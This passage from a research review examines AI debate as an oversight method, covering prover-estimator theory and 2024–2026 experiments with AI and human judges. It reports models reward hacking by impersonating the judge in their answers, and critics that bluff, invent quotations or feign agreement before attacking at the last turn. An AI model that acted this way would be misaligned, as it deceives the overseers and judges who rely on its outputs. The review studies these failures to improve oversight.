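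Their defence is strongest for subjects such as medicine, where many separate studies support the same conclusion. It is weaker for mathematics, where one wrong line can invalidate a proof, although people can check each line with near certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use software such as Lean to check the mathematical subclaims and have debaters argue about the rest. This wouldn't help with a long argument in ordinary language that has many essential steps, like the honest physics arguments at OpenAI.

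The designers could admit more fragile arguments by choosing a larger ρ, but the reward for honesty would then shrink quickly. With five splits, the guaranteed reward is 1 point in 4,096 when ρ is 4 and 1 in 729 million when ρ is 30. The margin η would have to be smaller still, and the computation the estimator needs grows with the square of 1/η, so treating honest proponents more fairly requires more computation.

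The estimator also has a burden, though a lighter one. He has to put a number on his doubt about each subclaim, rather than just say that a long argument probably contains an error, and he loses points if the numbers are inconsistent or a person finds that they were wrong. This stops him from defeating a true claim with vague doubts, but only if the argument is stable.

### A first attempt to train it

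In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defended one answer, and the estimator gave probabilities for the prover's subclaims. Both started as copies of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

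Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match its probabilities to the judge's verdicts and the prover to earn a higher score. They updated the estimator five times as often as the prover. Under the theory, the estimator should get more updates because it is assumed to have time to adapt to the prover's current behavior.

Neither model clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one round of training to the next. The prover's average score was mostly negative, and it behaved almost exactly as it had before training. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest was trained for 120 rounds over four days.

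A sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model shows two of the problems. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and checking subclaims that don't support a claim doesn't help the judge evaluate it. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had the passage, and the prover has no mistake to exploit when the estimator's answers are close to guesses.

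Guan and Hou conclude that training real models under rules that would reward honesty between ideal players doesn't necessarily make them honest. This is a reasonable worry, since the theorem assumes an estimator that nobody knows how to build. But they also call the failures structural and say that model size didn't cause them, which their experiment can't establish. They list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and their largest model was far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They also write in their summary that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the prover barely changed.

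The experiment also differed from the protocol in the theorem, where the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator separately on the judge's verdicts. They describe ordinary recursive debate as a baseline but report no results for it, so we can't tell whether these models would have learned more under simpler rules. The study is a short symposium paper by two people, and its negative result is weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve.

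Guan and Hou's study provides no evidence about obfuscation, because they kept the debates short to save computing power and didn't include any arguments with deliberately hidden errors. They recommend first checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both models together. Once that works, researchers could give the prover long arguments with a known hidden flaw and see whether the estimator still performs well against it.

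## Do critics sway judges too easily in experiments with AI debaters?

Researchers have had more success with simpler kinds of debate than Guan and Hou had with prover-estimator debate. Michael and colleagues reported positive results with human debaters in 2023. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges, and that the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

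*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained a model to win such debates. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, the judge became more accurate as the debater got stronger. But the judge again saw only quotations from the stories being debated, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right ones. Each debater also had its own answer to defend. Several experiments from 2026 are better tests of whether objecting is too easy, because the judge sees the whole problem and one side's only job is to criticise the other's answer.

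### Training a critic to attack

Developers increasingly train language models by having another AI model, the judge, score their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The trained model often learns to get high scores from the judge without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this.

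One copy of a model, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem. Another copy, Bob, reads her solution and writes a critique. A smaller, weaker model, the judge, then reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge does this eight times. If it decides that her answer is correct six times, Alice scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25. Both copies learn from their scores, while the judge stays the same. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

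When Alice trained without Bob, her scores kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. So a proponent can also easily sway a weak judge if nobody objects.

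With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the last two figures, but that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that her accuracy then stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

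This worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment. In preliminary runs without a limit, they grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. This is probably because when Bob nearly always wins, Alice scores close to zero whether she is right or wrong, so she can't learn from her scores to be right.

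Bob pointed out real mistakes, but he also wrote in bold and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". He complained that the wording of the problem was ambiguous, for example about whether a number had to be real. Some of his prompts included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, because he scored points only when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

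Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play. He sees Alice's solution before he writes, so he can adapt his attack to it, whereas she has to write a solution that will withstand any attack he might choose.

They also say the test is partly meant to be hard for Alice. Developers would keep only her first answer once the model is in use, so they don't mind whether Bob is honest as long as he improves her answers. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that his empty attacks don't inspire confidence, and that a word limit might prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

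The order of play can't be the whole explanation, because the debate stayed fairly balanced when Bob had only 100 words, even though he still saw Alice's solution first. Kenton and colleagues also blame the judge's preference for long texts. But a longer critique usually contains more objections too, so we can't tell from these runs whether the judge responded to the number of words or, like the inattentive students in the 1984 experiment, to the number of points.

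### What a weaker judge believes

The quality of the judge matters too. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited its assessments to fewer than fifty words. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. The judge often accepted these claims, although it could have checked them against the text it had.

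This weakened judge's verdicts matched the truth more closely when Alice could reply to Bob than when he had the last word, and Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the ordinary judge and no reply. Her replies, like his critiques, used capitals and accusations. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference. An objector therefore seems to gain most from speaking last when the judge can't check the objection without help.

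In a separate test, the researchers gave Bob a fixed set of Alice's solutions and rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to defend her when she was right. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers asked him directly, but he made slow progress in convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was stubborn, or that its verdicts varied too much for Bob to learn from them. If so, a judge that gives way to long attacks isn't necessarily easy to persuade of the truth.

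### When judges reject correct answers

A second team, in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, trained debaters in nearly the same way and measured more directly how often the critic defeated a correct solution. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge was a much smaller Llama model, and the problems again came from mathematics competitions. As training went on, the judge rejected correct solutions more often.

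The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, calling one "not sufficient as a proof", for instance. Like the corporate experts Michaels describes, it asked for a higher standard of proof rather than identifying a mistake. When the critic had two turns, it learned to say first that the solution seemed correct and to attack it only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

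Yet the proposer's solutions became more accurate in all of these runs. This is possible because training depends on differences between scores. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. The proposer usually loses, but it wins five times as often with a correct solution as with an incorrect one, so it learns to give correct solutions. A critic does the most harm when the judge stops distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, as may have happened when Bob had no word limit.

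The team blames the critic's behaviour on its incentives and on the fact that it spoke last. The critic had no reason to be honest and gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. The team suggests penalising the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. The reported results come from only one training run of each kind, so another run might have turned out differently.

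*Debate with self play best of n optimization*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, found less harm from a stronger critic. An AI model wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal mathematics, and then 50 critiques of each solution. Instead of training the models, the researchers calculated what would happen if each side could pick its most persuasive output from a sample of a given size.

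Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. Adding a reply from the proposer helped in programming and logic but hurt in formal mathematics.

This suggests that a more persuasive critic doesn't necessarily make the results worse. But picking the best of ten critiques can reveal only what the model already does fairly often, while training can make rare behaviour common, such as praising a solution and then attacking it at the last moment. Arcadia Alignment also ran its main critic without private reasoning. The critic often announced a flaw, realised that it wasn't one and moved on to another, so a judge had grounds to distrust it by the time it found a real mistake.

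The two approaches also differ on whether a critic needs any training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The tasks, models and methods all vary, so we can't say which of these accounts for the discrepancy.

### Critics that may agree

A critic has less reason to invent objections if it is free to approve the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) allowed this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in experiments on code, logic puzzles and olympiad mathematics. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model decided whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model of the same family judged whether the solution was correct. Elasky et al. compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. None of the models received training during the experiment.

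The critic helped in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects. On logic puzzles, it raised the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points for both pairs of models tested. It also raised accuracy by 7.6 points for one of three pairs on code, and by 2.5 and 5 points for two of three pairs on mathematics.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the team's paper on the code and logic experiments, breaks down the judges' errors. In the three pairs that benefited, judges with a critic accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while rejecting roughly the same share of right answers. These critics therefore did more than spread doubt, which alone would have led judges to reject more right answers too.

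Yet the judges depended heavily on the critic. Elasky and colleagues tested three pairs of models and report the judges' recall, which is roughly the share of answers they labelled correctly. Recall fell from 90% when the critic was right to 56% when it was wrong for one pair, from 88% to 47% for another, and from 78% to 52% for the third. The researchers conclude that the judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking the solution themselves, even though they had been told to check it.

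An invented example shows how a judge can copy a critic's mistakes and still improve. Suppose there are 700 correct solutions and 300 wrong ones. On its own, the judge accepts 105 of the wrong ones and rejects 20 of the correct ones. The critic approves 80 wrong solutions and attacks 20 correct ones. If the judge always copies the critic, its accuracy is 100% when the critic is right and 0% when the critic is wrong, which is the largest gap possible. But it now accepts 80 wrong solutions instead of 105, and still rejects only 20 correct ones.

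As in the example, the real critics usually erred by approving a wrong answer rather than by inventing a flaw in a right one. Much of the fall in recall may therefore come from judges trusting a critic's approval too much, which is a weakness but doesn't give objectors an advantage.

The falls may also exaggerate the critic's influence, because a critic tends to make mistakes on hard questions, which the judge might have got wrong anyway. Elasky and colleagues similarly warn against comparing the three pairs, because the few mistakes a better critic makes are on harder questions. The judge and critic may also share blind spots if they come from the same model family. Researchers could measure the critic's influence directly by showing a judge the same solutions with a correct critique, with a mistaken one and with none.

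*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more optimistic account of the judges than the team's later post. It reports that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. In a review of transcripts, the judge in the larger Qwen pair did its own checking in 98% of the debates it had judged correctly. The judge in the gpt-oss pair, which got no benefit from a critic on code, did so in only 31% of such debates, compared with 82% after consultancy.

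But the larger Qwen pair also had the biggest fall in recall, 41 points. A possible explanation is that the 98% comes only from debates with correct verdicts. The judge may have checked less carefully in the debates it got wrong, or checked and still made the critic's mistake.

Further rounds of argument added little. In the pairs that benefited on code and logic, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening agreed 94 to 99% of the time with judges who read the full debate. The critic therefore contributed mainly through its first opinion rather than its skill in answering the proposer's replies.

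Extra argument made judges less accurate when only one side spoke. In mathematics, Elasky and colleagues scored judges giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The judge in the larger Qwen pair scored 0.64 after reading the solution alone and 0.54 after the proposer also argued for it. In the transcripts, a proposer's speeches made judges agree with it more often when it was wrong. Easily swayed judges therefore don't always favour critics.

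A reader of the post objected that letting the critic agree makes the exchange a more elaborate way of marking answers, not an adversarial debate. The team accepts that the format isn't adversarial and plans to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats in training. The distinction matters because Bob, in the DeepMind experiment, also began by confirming correct solutions and stopped once he lost points for it. Critics like these may also stop being fair if developers reward them only for objecting.

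### Rhetoric and speaking order with human judges

People may be harder to fool than small language models, or they may be fooled by different things. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories. In each debate, two AI debaters who knew the whole story accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. Each debater described the case, argued for its accusation and then replied to the other. Each participant judged one debate.

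The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include one of four kinds of manipulation: wordiness, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated returns to what that side had said first. They did this sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent person, to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, with a range from slightly below zero to 22.3. The verbose side also had an extra supporting reason, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown that people prefer longer arguments with the same content.

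These figures probably overstate how well such tricks usually work. Before showing a manipulated debate to people, Liu and colleagues tested it on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. On the other hand, unlike a system in a real training programme, the debaters were following simple instructions and hadn't trained against human judges.

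Speaking order appeared to matter more than rhetoric. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker 59% of the time even when that speaker was wrong. The second speaker had the last word in every debate, so this counts against the idea that the last word always wins.

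However, this evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of participants. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every version of each story. The suspect accused first may simply have looked guiltier, which could easily happen by chance with so few stories. Running each debate in both orders would have ruled this out.

Participants who recognised a manipulation resisted it better. Of the 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48% chose it, compared with 63% of the others. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. We can't tell whether attention to physical evidence made people more accurate or careful readers were more likely to notice it.

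An earlier experiment with an AI judge found the opposite effect of speaking order. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the one who spoke second. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument within the same round and had the final word.

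People and AI judges may respond differently to order, or order may matter differently for opinions than for detective stories. Either way, we shouldn't assume that speaking last helps a critic equally with every judge, or that it always helps.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater lies only if it believes something other than what it argues. But most experiments on AI debate assign a debater an incorrect answer without checking whether it knows the answer is incorrect. A debater that believes a false answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the true one.

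Carro and colleagues first asked four language models for their opinion on each question several times, in different wordings, and discarded any question on which a model changed its answer. They then told each model that the judge held certain views, chosen to conflict with the model's own, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. In the debates themselves, the judge had instructions to be objective.

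The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy. This gives some support to the premise that lying is hard. But another language model that compared arguments side by side gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs, particularly for clarity and relevance.

Since these were matters of opinion, the result shows an advantage for sincerity rather than for truth. A model arguing sincerely for a false belief would presumably have the same advantage. Both debaters also had a position to defend, so the advantage did not come from being a proponent or an objector.

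### Human and AI judges compared

If the problem is a weak judge, a human judge might do better than a small language model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both kinds of judge on debates about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each turn had at most 100 words, and the two copies wrote at the same time, so neither gained from speaking second.

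The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments, with roughly equal numbers holding true and false general beliefs about each subject. In the main debate experiment, people chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the gain after debate might have come from judges becoming unsure. Judges who forgot what they had believed and guessed between the two statements would be right half the time, which is better than 41.3%. The final accuracy of 57.6% is higher than 50%, but the percentages imply that the debate experiment had only 92 judges, so that difference could be chance. The difference of about nine points between the final results for debate and consultancy could be chance too.

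Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this wasn't statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges started out right far more often than the people did, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate did help some of the AI judges.

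The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs. Claude judges with false beliefs were right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards, while those with true beliefs went from 91.4% to 93.4%. Hearing both sides seems to have given each group material to support what it already believed. Consultancy, in which one speaker argues unopposed, had the opposite effect. It raised the accuracy of judges with false beliefs from 11% to 21% and lowered that of judges with true beliefs from 92% to 75%. An unopposed speaker was better at changing these judges' minds, whether their beliefs were true or false.

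Using several judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When the researchers combined the answers of groups of people by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. Panels of Claude judges gained little from voting. When three of them discussed their verdicts, outnumbered judges who were right gave in 25.8% of the time, and outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the wrong judges switched more often than the right ones gave in. These discussions suggest that conformity can help a false answer survive, but somebody had defended each answer.

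### Which experiments isolate the objector?

The mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues and in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* come closest, because their critics gained only when the judge rejected the proposer's answer and never had to offer one of their own. They show that a trained critic can defeat correct answers with bad objections. But the critic always saw the solution before arguing and, in most versions, also spoke last, so we can't separate the effect of its role from the effect of the speaking order.

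DeepMind's judge also only had to decide whether Alice was correct, not whether her answer met a demanding standard of proof. Bob's advantage therefore came from the judge's weaknesses and the format of the debate.

Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the proposer, so their results measure how useful an independent second opinion is. The debates run by Liu, Carro and their colleagues, like the earlier ones, gave both sides something to defend, so they can show only whether rhetoric, sincerity or speaking order affects a verdict.

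Researchers could isolate the effect of the debater's role by having equally capable models defend and attack each of a fixed set of right and wrong solutions, using the same number of words. They would run every exchange twice, with the proposer speaking last in one version and the critic in the other. They could then compare how often bad objections persuade the judge with how often wrong solutions do. Repeating the experiment with a judge who may answer "not proven" would show how much more the critic gains when raising doubt is enough to win.
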